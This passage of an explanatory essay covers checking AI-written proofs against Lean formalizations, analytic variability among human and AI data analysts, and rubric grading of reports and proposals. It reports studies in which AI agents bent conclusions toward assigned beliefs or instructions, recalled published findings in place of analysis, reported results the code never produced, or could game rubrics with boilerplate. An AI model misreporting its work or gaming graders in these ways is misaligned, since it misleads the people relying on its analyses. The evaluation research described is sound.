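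(x − 1)²(x + 1)

and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues mainly target a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, or "blow up", in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on September 8, 2026, presented an AI-generated proof that such a flow can blow up, along with a Lean formalization. They compared the proof with the formalization and found that some of the steps differ.

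The clearest mismatch is in a lemma about solving Nφ = F, where Nφ is the rate of change of φ in a fixed direction on a two-dimensional surface. The written proof bounds φ's derivatives up to order m using bounds on F's derivatives up to order m + 4, while the Lean version requires bounds on F's derivatives up to order m + 5.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. Both split F into waves, each with a frequency k made of two whole numbers. Every derivative of F that is under control shrinks the high-frequency waves by another factor of about |k|. Taking m derivatives of φ uses up m of these factors, and solving the equation uses up one more, which leaves:

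written proof: (m + 4) − m − 1 = 3

Lean proof: (m + 5) − m − 1 = 4

In two dimensions, the series has a finite sum if more than two factors are left, so three are enough. The written estimate therefore looks right, and the Lean proof assumes more than it needs. The Lean proof still reaches the final theorem, so the extra derivative evidently caused no problem. But Lean has not checked the lemma as OpenAI printed it.

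Bastounis and colleagues found another mismatch in a bound on the fluid's pressure, where the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument. When they told GPT-6 Astra which passages worried them, it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but they explicitly make no claim about whether the written proof is right. They argue that the written proof still needs ordinary peer review. The Lean proof is enough to establish that the theorem is true, but they are clearly right that a Lean translation can't be used to grade the written proof, because the same method would have passed the wrong proof about p(x).

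OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a direct reply. Buzzard's questions are a partial answer because they set a narrower standard. Buzzard asks whether the Lean statement matches and whether the code proves it, but not whether the code follows the written argument.

The official English statement of a problem can also differ from what most experts want to know, and no comparison with Lean could reveal that. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the official problem statement from 2000 lets solvers add an external force to the fluid. OpenAI's proof depends on a very contrived force, while most experts had in mind a fluid with no such force. Three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method can't work without one. The proof answers the official question, but the mathematician Luis Silvestre says that the most important problem is still unsolved.

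### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument starts from a number that may not exist. Take an equation with whole-number coefficients that contains a number n and some other unknowns. Let N be the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, and let r = 1/(N + 1). A textbook then claims that

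(r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1

The algebra is trivial, but the claim makes sense only if N exists. N doesn't exist for the equation x + y − n = 0, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. Lean can still accept a translation of the claim, because its function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The code would then use N = 0 and r = 1 without raising an error.

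Bastounis and colleagues prove that if the equation has at least nine other unknowns, no program can always determine whether N exists. This would be true even if the program could solve the halting problem, a question that no program can always answer. More complicated definitions make the problem harder, without limit.

The proof looks sound but matters little in practice. It shows that no translator can always give either a faithful translation or a correct verdict that none exists. As Bastounis and colleagues accept, it does not rule out a translator that may answer "I don't know".

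A translator also doesn't have to know whether N exists. It could write "if N is the smallest such number, then the equation for r holds", or list the existence of N as a separate claim to prove. Mathlib, for example, contains a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody has proved.

The mistakes people have found are also much simpler, and include a forgotten zero, a missing case and a corollary in place of the main theorem. A competent reader could check for each of these without solving an undecidable problem. In practice, it helps to look out for default values, such as the one assigned to the smallest member of an empty set.

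### What would settle it

For a single important theorem, two teams could write the formal statement separately and then prove in Lean that their definitions agree. They could also test the definitions against known facts, such as that the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements. A wrong definition would probably give a different number. If someone read, say, 100 lines an hour, the classification's 5,600 lines of definitions would take 56 hours, or seven working days, which is very little time for a theorem this important.

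For a written proof, somebody would have to match every numbered lemma to a Lean theorem with the same assumptions and conclusion. In the Navier–Stokes case, a good start would be to prove the lemma with m + 4 derivatives in Lean.

Nobody yet knows how often "checked in Lean" claims overstate what Lean has checked. OpenAI's release would be a good place to measure this. About 250 of its papers have Lean code, not counting the 38 or so with a known gap. Two experts could independently compare the formal and informal statements in a random sample of 100 of these papers. If they found no mismatches, the true rate would very probably be below 3%. The comparison would take 400 to 600 hours at the pace of Feng and colleagues' annotators. Giving the same sample to the newest models, without telling them where to look, would show how much of this work they could do.

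## Does a data set have one right analysis?

A question about data is usually less precise than a theorem written in Lean, which has one exact statement, even if it isn't the intended one. If several competent analysts use the same survey to determine whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, they will probably reach different answers. Researchers call this spread of results analytic variability.

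Researchers disagree about why analysts reach different results from the same data set. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, write that such discrepancies "do not arise from error or lack of expertise" and attribute them to an accumulation of reasonable decisions. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, are more cautious. They point out that when nobody knows the right answer, disagreement could reflect legitimate uncertainty, but it could also come from analysts favouring a conclusion they prefer. Anyone who marks data analyses has to decide between these explanations, because a marker should fail errors and pass reasonable choices.

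### Nine houses and a train station

Suppose a town opens a train station, and a client asks whether it raised nearby house prices. Nine houses sold once before the opening and once after. The prices are invented and are in thousands of dollars.

| House | Location | Before | After | Gain | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Near | 100 | 118 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | Near | 100 | 122 | 22 | 22 |
| 3 | Near | 120 | 144 | 24 | 20 |
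| 4 | Near | 80 | 96 | 16 | 20 |
| 5 | Near | 100 | 145 | 45 | 45 |
| 6 | Far | 200 | 230 | 30 | 15 |
| 7 | Far | 200 | 226 | 26 | 13 |
| 8 | Far | 240 | 276 | 36 | 15 |
| 9 | Far | 200 | 234 | 34 | 17 |

The first analyst measures gains in dollars and leaves out house 5 because its owner added a bedroom between the two sales. The nearby houses gained $20,000 on average and the distant ones $31,500. A standard t-test gives a p-value of 0.007, which means that a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time if the station made no difference. The analyst concludes that the station reduced the gains of nearby houses.

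The second analyst also drops house 5 but measures gains in percentages. Nearby houses gained 20% and distant ones 15%, a difference with a p-value of 0.005, so the station seems to have helped. Neither analyst made an arithmetic mistake. Nearby houses gained fewer dollars largely because they were cheaper to begin with, which is a reason to compare percentages, but the dollar gain is the amount an owner can spend.

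The result also depends on which houses are included and which test is used. A third analyst keeps house 5, reasoning that the owner may have built the bedroom because of the station. The gap in percentages doubles to 10 points, but the p-value of the t-test rises to about 0.12, because this one unusual house makes the nearby group much more variable. A rank test, which uses only the order of the gains, gives a p-value of 0.016 for the same nine houses, because every nearby house gained more than every distant one.

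A fourth analyst drops house 5 again, goes back to dollars and fits a regression that adjusts for the starting price. The estimated difference is now $7,200 in favor of the nearby houses, with a standard error of $7,300, so there is no clear effect either way.

### What human analysts do

In the best-known experiment of this kind, in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams to use the same football data to test whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89 to one of 2.93, where 1 means no difference. That range runs from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to nearly three times the odds. Neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained the spread.

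*AI "Errors"* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) describes a larger experiment in finance, in which 164 teams received the same 720 million trades in a European stock index future and tested the same six hypotheses. One hypothesis was that market efficiency had not changed over time. The teams had to decide how to measure efficiency, how often to sample the data, and whether to drop outliers or the opening and closing periods.

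The middle half of the teams' estimates covered a range about as wide as the standard error of a single estimate. If the estimates were normally distributed, and sampling error was independent of the variation between teams, a standard error that included both would be about 24% larger than the one each team reported. Albert Menkveld and colleagues, who ran the experiment, call the uncertainty added by variation between teams the nonstandard error. Feedback to the teams reduced it by 47% over four stages.

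Organisers of such projects may have picked questions on which they expected disagreement. To address this, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. They gave one claim from each study, with the original data, to at least five analysts. In all, 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses.

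Only 34% of the reanalyses that allowed a comparison came within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect, and 57% came within 0.20. The conclusions were more stable: 74% of the reanalyses agreed with the original study, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. These figures contradict the press release, *Same Data, Different Results* (Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, 2026), which says that the analysts' conclusions were "completely different" from the original ones.

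For 34 of the 100 claims, every reanalyst agreed with the original. If each reanalysis had a 74% chance of agreeing, independent of the others, all five would have agreed on only about 22% of the claims, so some claims are evidently more robust than others. Claims from experiments held up better than claims from observational data. Analysts who rated their own expertise highly didn't get results closer to the published ones, and analyses that peers rated as high-quality didn't agree with the original more often than medium-quality ones.

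The true figures for published research could be worse, because Aczel and colleagues had to leave out studies whose data they couldn't obtain or whose results they couldn't reproduce with the published method. The reanalysts had also seen the original studies, so some may have stayed closer to the original approach and others may have looked for something different.

### AI analysts disagree too

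In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 Claude Code agents analysed ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500. One question was whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it grew by about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found that it fell by about 4.6% a year. Both results are right, because the price of a share roughly doubled over the period.

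The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variation in the estimates. Within each group, the middle half of the estimates spanned no more than 0.25 percentage points. When the question asked about an exactly defined quantity, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, all 150 agents found that it fell. Gao and Xiao therefore separate ambiguity in the question from choices about how to estimate an agreed quantity. Whoever asked the question can remove its ambiguity, which better analysts can't do.

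The agents' agreement is also poor evidence that they are right. After reading criticism from other AI agents, many changed their methods, but the spread of their results stayed almost the same. After they saw the five top-rated reports, the spread fell by 80% to 99% among agents using certain measures, mostly because they imitated those reports. On trading volume, where the top reports were split between dollars and shares, 78 of the 90 agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars.

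Agents can also share habits without copying each other. Huang, Menkveld and Yu had GPT-5.2 repeat the 164-team experiment. Its estimates were usually less spread out than the human ones, but on the more complex hypotheses they were centred on different values, mainly because the model nearly always chose the same kind of trend line. The researchers call these deviations "AI errors", in quotation marks, and take no position on whether the model was wrong, since some of the human choices were debatable.

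Some differences between analyses are accidents of the code rather than errors or deliberate choices. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) had six models analyse records of government appointments in New Brunswick, with ten attempts at each combination of settings, 480 in total. Results differed even at temperature zero, the setting that should make a model most predictable. For example, the code handled missing values differently, or sorted tied records in a different order, which changed the record that counted as a person's first appointment. There is no good reason to prefer one order of tied records when studying reappointments, so an analyst should check whether the order affects the result.

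### Beliefs and instructions

Chance and habit don't fully explain why analyses of the same data differ. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about immigration, then told them all to analyse the same international survey rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

Agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration increases support for the welfare state, while those with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report a decrease. The average gap between their estimates was 0.020, which is 72% of the 0.028 gap found among 42 human teams with known views on immigration who analysed the same data.

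The two sets of agents got nearly the same results in the first round, then gradually diverged. When both got similar small negative estimates, an anti-immigration agent treated them as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent blamed differences between countries and added controls for them. Either reaction could be reasonable. The problem is that which estimates an agent questioned depended on its belief.

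Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes. A gap of 0.008 remained, 40% of the original. Because the true effect was now zero, analyses that reported an effect in either direction were wrong, although each had passed a review for major errors.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found no such effect on the same immigration question. They ran newer versions of Claude Code and Codex 20 times each, and a stated anti-immigration belief left the average estimates practically unchanged. The newer language models may be harder to influence. The measurements also differ, because Alizadeh and colleagues averaged the estimates from all the statistical models each agent fitted, whereas Miao and colleagues used the estimate from the one each agent picked.

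Direct instructions had a much larger effect. Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the number of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5. Someone who checked only the estimates would have missed the change in Claude Code's conclusions.

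### How much of the spread is error?

Bertran and colleagues come closest to testing whether a data set has one right analysis. They ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three data sets, with instructions ranging from sceptical prompts to open requests for the strongest possible support. An AI auditor read the full record of each run, including the code, and passed 3,303 runs (67%). Among the runs that passed, estimates for a question about television news still ranged from negative to positive.

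The audit narrowed the differences. It rejected 57% of the runs with the most aggressive instructions and 23% of those with neutral ones. But Bertran and colleagues don't say what percentage of the spread remained. They could calculate it as the interquartile range (the width of the middle half) of the passing estimates divided by that of all the estimates.

In Miao and colleagues' experiment, 86% of the reported analyses passed an AI review, and a majority of human reviewers passed 78% of a sample of 40. The analyses that passed still varied widely. All the published gaps cover only these analyses, so nobody has measured how much of the original spread remained after screening.

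The screening is also less reliable than it appears from those pass rates. Miao and colleagues' reviewers saw a structured summary of each analysis, with about as much detail as a published paper gives. The human reviewers' agreement was only 0.30 on a scale similar to kappa, so another panel might have passed a different set of analyses.

A careful expert can find weaknesses that a general screen would miss. For *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), a medical expert examined five alternative analyses that one AI agent had produced and a model had rated as highly consequential. Two suggested important changes to the published findings, but the expert thought they were probably less defensible than the original analyses. The other three offered only limited qualifications. Five cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but they show why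 alternative results shouldn't all count as equally good evidence.

Bertran and colleagues are right that reasonable choices can produce large disagreements, as the case of trading volume shows. But the evidence isn't enough to support their claim that the disagreements in human studies don't come from error.

### Marking against a published result

The simplest way to mark an AI analyst is to give it the data from a published study and compare its answer with the published one. This method would have failed 66% of the reanalyses by human experts in Aczel and colleagues' study if it required an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one, and 26% if it compared only conclusions. Some of those reanalyses were surely wrong, so these figures are upper limits on the share that would have been failed wrongly, but they are far too high for an exam.

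Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether AI agents could reproduce 72 published estimates about immigration and welfare. When the agents had only a description of the methods, they matched at most about 1% of the estimates exactly. Claude Code got the direction and statistical significance right for 69% of the estimates, and Codex did so for 78%. Once the agents had the original code, they matched all the estimates.

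Some choices appeared only in the code, not in the article or its supplement. In one survey year, for example, 999,996 in the income column meant "no answer", and the agents had to guess how the researchers had handled it. The published table also contained a typographical error, an extra star that overstated the significance of one estimate, so a perfect reproduction would lose a mark there.

Checking answers against a published result can also lead to false acceptance. In Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs, some agents recalled the published findings on red cards instead of analysing the data, and this check would have accepted their answers.

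A published result is a fair answer key if the task is to reproduce it and the agent has the code or a complete description, but a poor one for judging how well an agent analyses data when it makes its own choices about the analysis.

### Accepting any justified analysis

One alternative is to accept every analysis that uses justified choices. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, built a system that could support this. For each of ten published papers, one AI agent listed the possible choices, and another rated each option before anyone had calculated a result. Of 1,857 options, it rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. Rating the options first prevents the agent from favouring those that give a preferred answer.

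Someone still has to check the rating agent's ratings. For three of the ten papers, the agent rated the paper's own main choice as invalid. Either those three papers, published in a leading management journal, rest on a bad choice, or the agent is too strict. Gao and Xiao leave researchers to decide which, and they do not name the papers.

No list of choices will be complete. Balaji and colleagues point out that about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from Bertran and colleagues' runs fell outside the fixed list used to classify them. Although 58% of the human finance teams worked with relative changes, none of Gao and Xiao's 150 agents did so on their own task. A marker that failed every analysis missing from an agent-written list could therefore fail a majority of human experts. A list can speed up marking, but an expert should read any analysis that isn't on it.

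### Reporting many results

Researchers can run every reasonable combination of analysis choices and report how the result varies. They call this a multiverse analysis, or a specification curve if they plot the estimates in order. Gao and Xiao ran 1,755 combinations for their ten papers, at a median cost of $56 per paper. They counted a combination as supporting a paper's conclusion if the effect kept its direction and the p-value stayed below 0.05. The highest share of supporting combinations was 78%, for one of two outcomes in a single paper. In two papers, no combination supported the conclusion.

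Trying different combinations of analysis choices is most useful for showing which choice matters. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the combinations that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used another definition. A reader can then ask which definition makes more sense, which is a much better question than whether to trust the paper.

The percentages need careful interpretation, because adding ten nearly identical versions of a dollar analysis of the train station would lower the share of results that favour the station without adding any evidence. Balaji and colleagues cite Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad's warning that most such studies don't justify the alternatives they include, and that an uncurated collection can become an analytic "black hole".

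Miao and colleagues use the spread to judge individual results. They collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration data that had passed review, 71% of them with a negative estimate. The central 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis. For any reported result, they then calculate an m-value:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at least as high, share with a result at least as low)

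If 3% of the analyses gave a result at least as high as the reported one, m would be 0.06. Of the results that human teams reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws. This is consistent with selective reporting, but it could also mean that human analysts and AI agents have different habits.

A low m-value shows that a result is unusual, not that it is wrong. Suppose 98 of 100 analysts overlook the same flaw in the data, and the two who correct it get the two highest estimates. Their m-values would be 0.02 and 0.04, so a marker that failed unusual results would fail the only two correct analyses.

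### Fixing the analysis in advance

Analysts can also write down their choices before they see any results, which makes it harder to pick a favourite afterwards. It helps to fix more than the quantity being estimated. Bertran and colleagues specified that quantity exactly, and their agents' results still varied widely. Miao and colleagues also fixed the quantity in advance, and the gap between opposing beliefs remained.

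The plan should include a rule for turning estimates into a conclusion. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for supportive results, 12 of its 20 plans had no such rule, and it declared support in at least 10 of those 12 runs.

A detailed enough plan can remove most of the variation. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the written method of one of the 29 teams that had analysed the football data, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's result.

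But fixing a plan in advance doesn't make it a good plan. All four train station analysts could have written their plans beforehand and disagreed just as much. If the person setting the test writes the plan, the agent's answer can again be compared with a reference answer, but the test then measures whether the agent can follow instructions, not whether it would have chosen a good method.

### Planting the answer

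The only way to be sure of the right answer is to simulate the data. Allen and Peterson simulated prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged, and built in the effect of the merger. The effect was delayed and differed between subgroups, so an analysis could get it wrong in realistic ways. They could then mark the conclusions of fourteen models as right or wrong. The models most likely to be right under neutral instructions were often the most easily swayed by hints about a desired result. Without knowing the true effect, Allen and Peterson couldn't have told whether those hints moved the models towards the right answer or away from it.

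The weakness is that whoever plants the answer also chooses an assumption that real data may not settle. Suppose every nearby house starts at $100,000 and every distant one at $200,000. In one simulation, all prices rise by 15% and the station adds another 5 percentage points nearby. In another, all prices rise by $30,000 and the station takes $10,000 off nearby. Both simulations produce final prices of $120,000 and $230,000, so an analyst couldn't tell from the data whether the station had raised nearby prices or lowered them. A wider mix of starting prices in each area would help distinguish the two, but real data don't always contain one.

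Simulations are therefore best for catching faulty methods. Shuffling real data can also catch them and keeps most of the messiness of the original, but it can only create data in which the true effect is zero.

### Telling error from choice

Held-out data can't settle these disputes, because models with different explanations may predict equally well. Four other checks would settle many of them:

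1. **Rerun the code and compare it with the report.** A mismatch is an error. When AI reviewers checked the code for Gao and Xiao's ten papers, they found about 45 serious problems, including an invalid procedure that an agent had labelled as a randomisation test. It would have produced a plausible number.
2. **Try the method on shuffled data.** If it finds a significant effect at the 5% level in far more than 5% of the shuffled data sets, the method is faulty for those data.
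3. **Rewrite the question so that it names the quantity.** If the disagreement disappears, as it would for trading volume, the question was ambiguous and neither analyst was wrong.
4. **Show the remaining choices to several experts and hide the results.** A choice that nearly all of them reject is probably an error, while one that divides them is a legitimate choice for now.

Researchers could apply the four checks in this order to an existing collection, such as the 504 reanalyses, and report the spread after each one. This would show how much of the disagreement comes from error, which is not yet known. The fourth check would take the most work. It would need more than three experts per analysis, because Miao and colleagues' reviewers agreed so little.

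In the train station example, the first check finds nothing wrong. The third determines whether to use dollars or percentages, once the client says which matters. House 5 is harder because how to treat it in the analysis depends on why the owner added a bedroom, which isn't recorded in the table. The owner could probably explain the reason.

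## Can rubrics grade data reports and research proposals?

Even if the owner of house 5 can settle what to do about the extra bedroom, somebody still has to judge the written report that the client receives about the train station. Lean can't check the report, and held-out sales can score only its predictions. A research proposal is even harder to test, because nobody has carried out the research yet. Graders of such work usually rely on a marking scheme, which researchers in this area call a rubric.

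### Building and applying a rubric

A rubric lists criteria, describes what earns each score, and sets how much each criterion counts. Subject experts often write rubrics, but researchers can also extract them from finished work. *Idea2Plan* (2025) turns each of 200 prominent machine-learning papers into a research idea and a list of the key components of a valid plan. A good plan that took a different approach from the paper might lack some of those components.

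*StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adapts its rubric from earlier work on judging mathematical modelling. The open part of the benchmark has 30 problems from modelling competitions. An AI agent has to clean the data, build a model and write a report, which Gemini 3 Pro grades. The criterion for the use of data has five parts, and the grader gives each part 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, starting at 0 and justifying any increase.

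Suppose the second train station analyst submits this report:

> We compared the prices of nine houses before and after the station opened. We left out house 5 because its owner had added a bedroom. Nearby houses gained 20% and distant ones 15% (t-test, p = 0.005). The station therefore raised nearby prices by about 5 percentage points.

A grader might score its use of data like this:

| Part | What earns 0 | Score | Reason |
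|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Invented numbers | 0.5 | Describes the sales but not their source |
| Processing | Raw data, no cleaning | 0.75 | Explains why house 5 is out |
| Statistical analysis | No statistical methods | 0.75 | Suitable test, but very few houses |
| Integration | Data unconnected to the model | 1 | The conclusion uses the figures directly |
| Validation | Results accepted without testing | 0 | No check that the result holds up |

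The average is 0.6, or 60 out of 100. Adding that a rank test on all nine houses gives a p-value of 0.016 would improve the report, and might raise validation to 0.5 and the total to 70. But none of the five parts clearly covers the report's biggest weakness, which is that nearby houses gained less in dollars than distant ones.

A report's score also depends on how the rubric weights its dimensions. Zhu and colleagues describe four equally weighted dimensions: structure, method, practicality, and the treatment of results and bias. But they split method into four scores, and their published averages give all seven scores equal weight, so method counts for 57% of the total. Two agents built on the same language model, MathModelAgent and LLM-MM-Agent, averaged 61.9 and 54.3. Weighting the four dimensions equally would change these averages to about 72 and 53.

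### Three ideas of a good analysis

*DSAEval* (2026) compares each answer with a reference answer. Its 641 problems come mostly from public data science notebooks and textbooks. Language models wrote the questions and reference answers, and programs and experts screened out nearly three quarters of the candidates. Two language models grade the agent's reasoning (30% of the total), code (30%) and final result (40%). A result as good as the reference earns only 5 or 6 out of 10, and only a better result can score higher. The graders also check that the report's claims come from the code, since a fluent report can describe results that the code never produced.

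The ranking of 13 agents barely changed under other weights, and the top agent lost first place only when code received all the weight.

The reference answer is a weaker point. In one published example, the task is to rate the sentiment of social media posts. The reference answer reduces words to their stems and then applies VADER, a program that looks words up in a list of positive and negative terms. It rates "finish amaz workout" as exactly neutral, almost certainly because "amaz" isn't on the list. In a sample run, an agent avoided this problem by scoring the original posts. The graders may accept other valid methods, but they have to identify this one as better.

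StatABench's open part has no reference answers, so the grader judges each report without comparing its findings with anything outside it. A report scores well if it is complete and well argued.

*Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DDR-Bench, a benchmark that checks an agent's findings against evidence outside its report. The agent gets a database and the name of a patient, a company or a person who wore a fitness tracker, but no question, so it decides what to investigate and when to stop. The researchers withhold related information, such as the doctors' notes on the patient. GPT-5 mini turned this information into a checklist of 2,058 facts, and more than 50 experts confirmed that an agent could infer them from the database. The score is the share of these facts that the agent's findings support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, averaging 48%.

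This is the most convincing of the three designs, because a doctor recorded the facts independently of the agent's analysis. Its main weakness is that it does not penalize false claims. An agent that reported ten true findings and ten false ones would score the same as one that reported only the ten true ones.

| | *DSAEval* | Zhu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of quality | Sound reasoning, working code, a result that matches or beats a reference | A complete and well-argued report | Support for facts in withheld material |
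| Weights | 30%, 30%, 40% | Seven equal scores | Equal for every fact |
| Agreement with people | Correlation of 0.87 | Average kappa of 0.41 and 0.51 for the two agents | F1 score of about 90% |

The F1 score accounts for both missed facts and wrongly credited ones. The 0.87 is based on marks from three doctoral students on all 641 answers by one agent. The researchers had used the same answers to drop a third model grader that disagreed badly with the students, so the figure is probably a little too high. Across all 13 agents, the two remaining model graders typically differed by one point out of 10 on an answer.

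### Close averages, low kappa

In StatABench, the model gave MathModelAgent's reports an average practicality score of 91.00 out of 100, close to the human average of 87.17. But agreement between the model and human scores was low, with a kappa of only 0.092.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A model and a person each grade 30 reports, and give every report either 95 or 65:

| | Person gives 95 | Person gives 65 |
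|---|---|---|
| Model gives 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Model gives 65 | 3 | 1 |

The model's average is 91 and the person's is 90. They agree on 23 of the 30 reports, or 77%. But the model gives 95 to 26 reports and the person to 25, so they would agree on 74% by chance:

(26 × 25 + 4 × 5) ÷ 30² = 0.744

Kappa is therefore (0.767 − 0.744) ÷ (1 − 0.744) = 0.09. Between them, the two graders call eight reports weak, but they agree on only one. The averages don't show this because the model's lower marks on some reports offset the person's lower marks on others.

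As with the two graders who each passed 90 of 100 proofs, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements bring kappa close to zero. With the same grader and the same criterion, practicality, LLM-MM-Agent's reports got lower marks. They averaged 69.00 from the model and 66.33 from people, and kappa was 0.520.

The kappa of 0.092 also reflects how Zhu and colleagues calculated it. They used Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two graders, and pooled the model with the human raters, so some of the disagreement may be between people. They also sorted the scores into 12 bands and used no weighting, so even scores of 90 and 95 counted as a complete disagreement. But kappa fell to 0.010 when they used eight wider bands, which put 90 and 95 together.

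The better average of 0.51 is also somewhat suspect. Zhu and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Pro as the grader because it had the highest kappa of three candidates, and the figures they used to choose it are identical to the ones they report for LLM-MM-Agent. The 0.41 for MathModelAgent is probably a fairer estimate. Agreement at that level may be good enough for comparing agents over many reports, but not for grading a single report.

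### Long-form tasks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses rubrics to measure how well models help scientists. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink explain in *Long-Form Tasks* that the institute wanted an alternative to short questions with one right answer, because these measure what a model knows but not whether it can plan an experiment with many linked decisions. The best test is a human uplift study, in which two groups attempt the same task, one with a model and the other with only the internet. These studies can take weeks and cost too much to repeat for every new model.

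A long-form task is a cheaper substitute. The model writes step-by-step instructions that would take an expert several hours, and a model grader scores them using a rubric that experts wrote. In one task, the instructions are for making a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the change spread to other plants.

The rubric has levels from 0 to 10, and each level includes all the requirements of the levels below. The grader works upwards and stops at the first requirement the plan misses. A score of 5 or more means the plan is feasible. Because one early omission can leave an otherwise excellent plan with a 2, the grader also gives a second score, with one to four points for each requirement met. It grades every plan ten times, and the institute reports the median.

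Human experts then checked a small sample of the plans that the grader had rated feasible, and lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. Often the plan relied on a generic vector (the DNA that carries the new gene into the plant), while the rubric required a named one. The experts followed the rubric closely, so the scores differed because the grader had failed to apply it. The models in this test date from late 2024, and a newer grader might well be stricter.

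The experts saw only plans that had passed, so the sample can't show how many good plans the grader failed. Pencharz and colleagues know that it fails some, because a valid method that isn't in the rubric gets a low score. Listing every valid method takes experts a lot of time, and little of that work can be reused for the next task.

### Judging research proposals

For research proposals, it is hard even to find human verdicts that a model should match. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 AI-written proposals for safety research from 1 (typical language-model output) to 5 (the standard of a full-time researcher). At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, other researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

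The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Transcripts show that 17% of the disagreements came from someone misreading a proposal, which discussion can fix. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and a rubric could set those weights. But 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, and no rubric can settle those.

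Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other experts would agree with the researcher about which proposal was better 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The 77% applies only to these clear cases, not to proposals in general.

The 60% is also weak evidence of skill. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would score 50% on average, with a standard error of 5.2 points. If all 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested had guessed independently, the best would typically have scored about 60%. Fable 5 was probably doing more than guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% at higher reasoning effort. The researchers' rubric seems to have helped too, since Fable 5 scored 46% without it.

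However, the models didn't follow the whole rubric. Each proposal answers a question, such as why defences that pass tests fail in real use, and the rubric told graders not to focus on how well the proposal answers it. When two proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations relied on that question 42% of the time. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs with the same question.

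Baig and colleagues found that two models released after Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better. Both scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and apparently couldn't search the web. The complaint is reasonable, and more time might well raise both figures.

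### Rewarding what is easy to list

The best argument for rubrics is that they can cover a whole piece of work, including the assumptions, the choice of method and the treatment of bias. People can also challenge a rubric. After the institute's experts and its grader disagreed about vectors, the institute could decide whether the name mattered and reword the requirement.

Separate scores also show developers what to fix. Zhou and Shbita added worked examples to the instructions for a small model that turns written descriptions into diagrams. The model's logic score rose from 68 to 81, but its combined score fell, so developers who saw only the combined score would have missed the improvement.

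Critics can reply that a rubric rewards whatever is easy to list, and StatABench provides some evidence for this. MathModelAgent fills in a fixed template, so its reports probably contain every required section. It scored 71.5 for structure, compared with 34.0 for LLM-MM-Agent, and Zhu and colleagues think the template is the likely reason. MathModelAgent won overall even though it scored only 14.5 for innovation, compared with LLM-MM-Agent's 65.5. An agent given the rubric could go further and add a generic paragraph about bias to every report.

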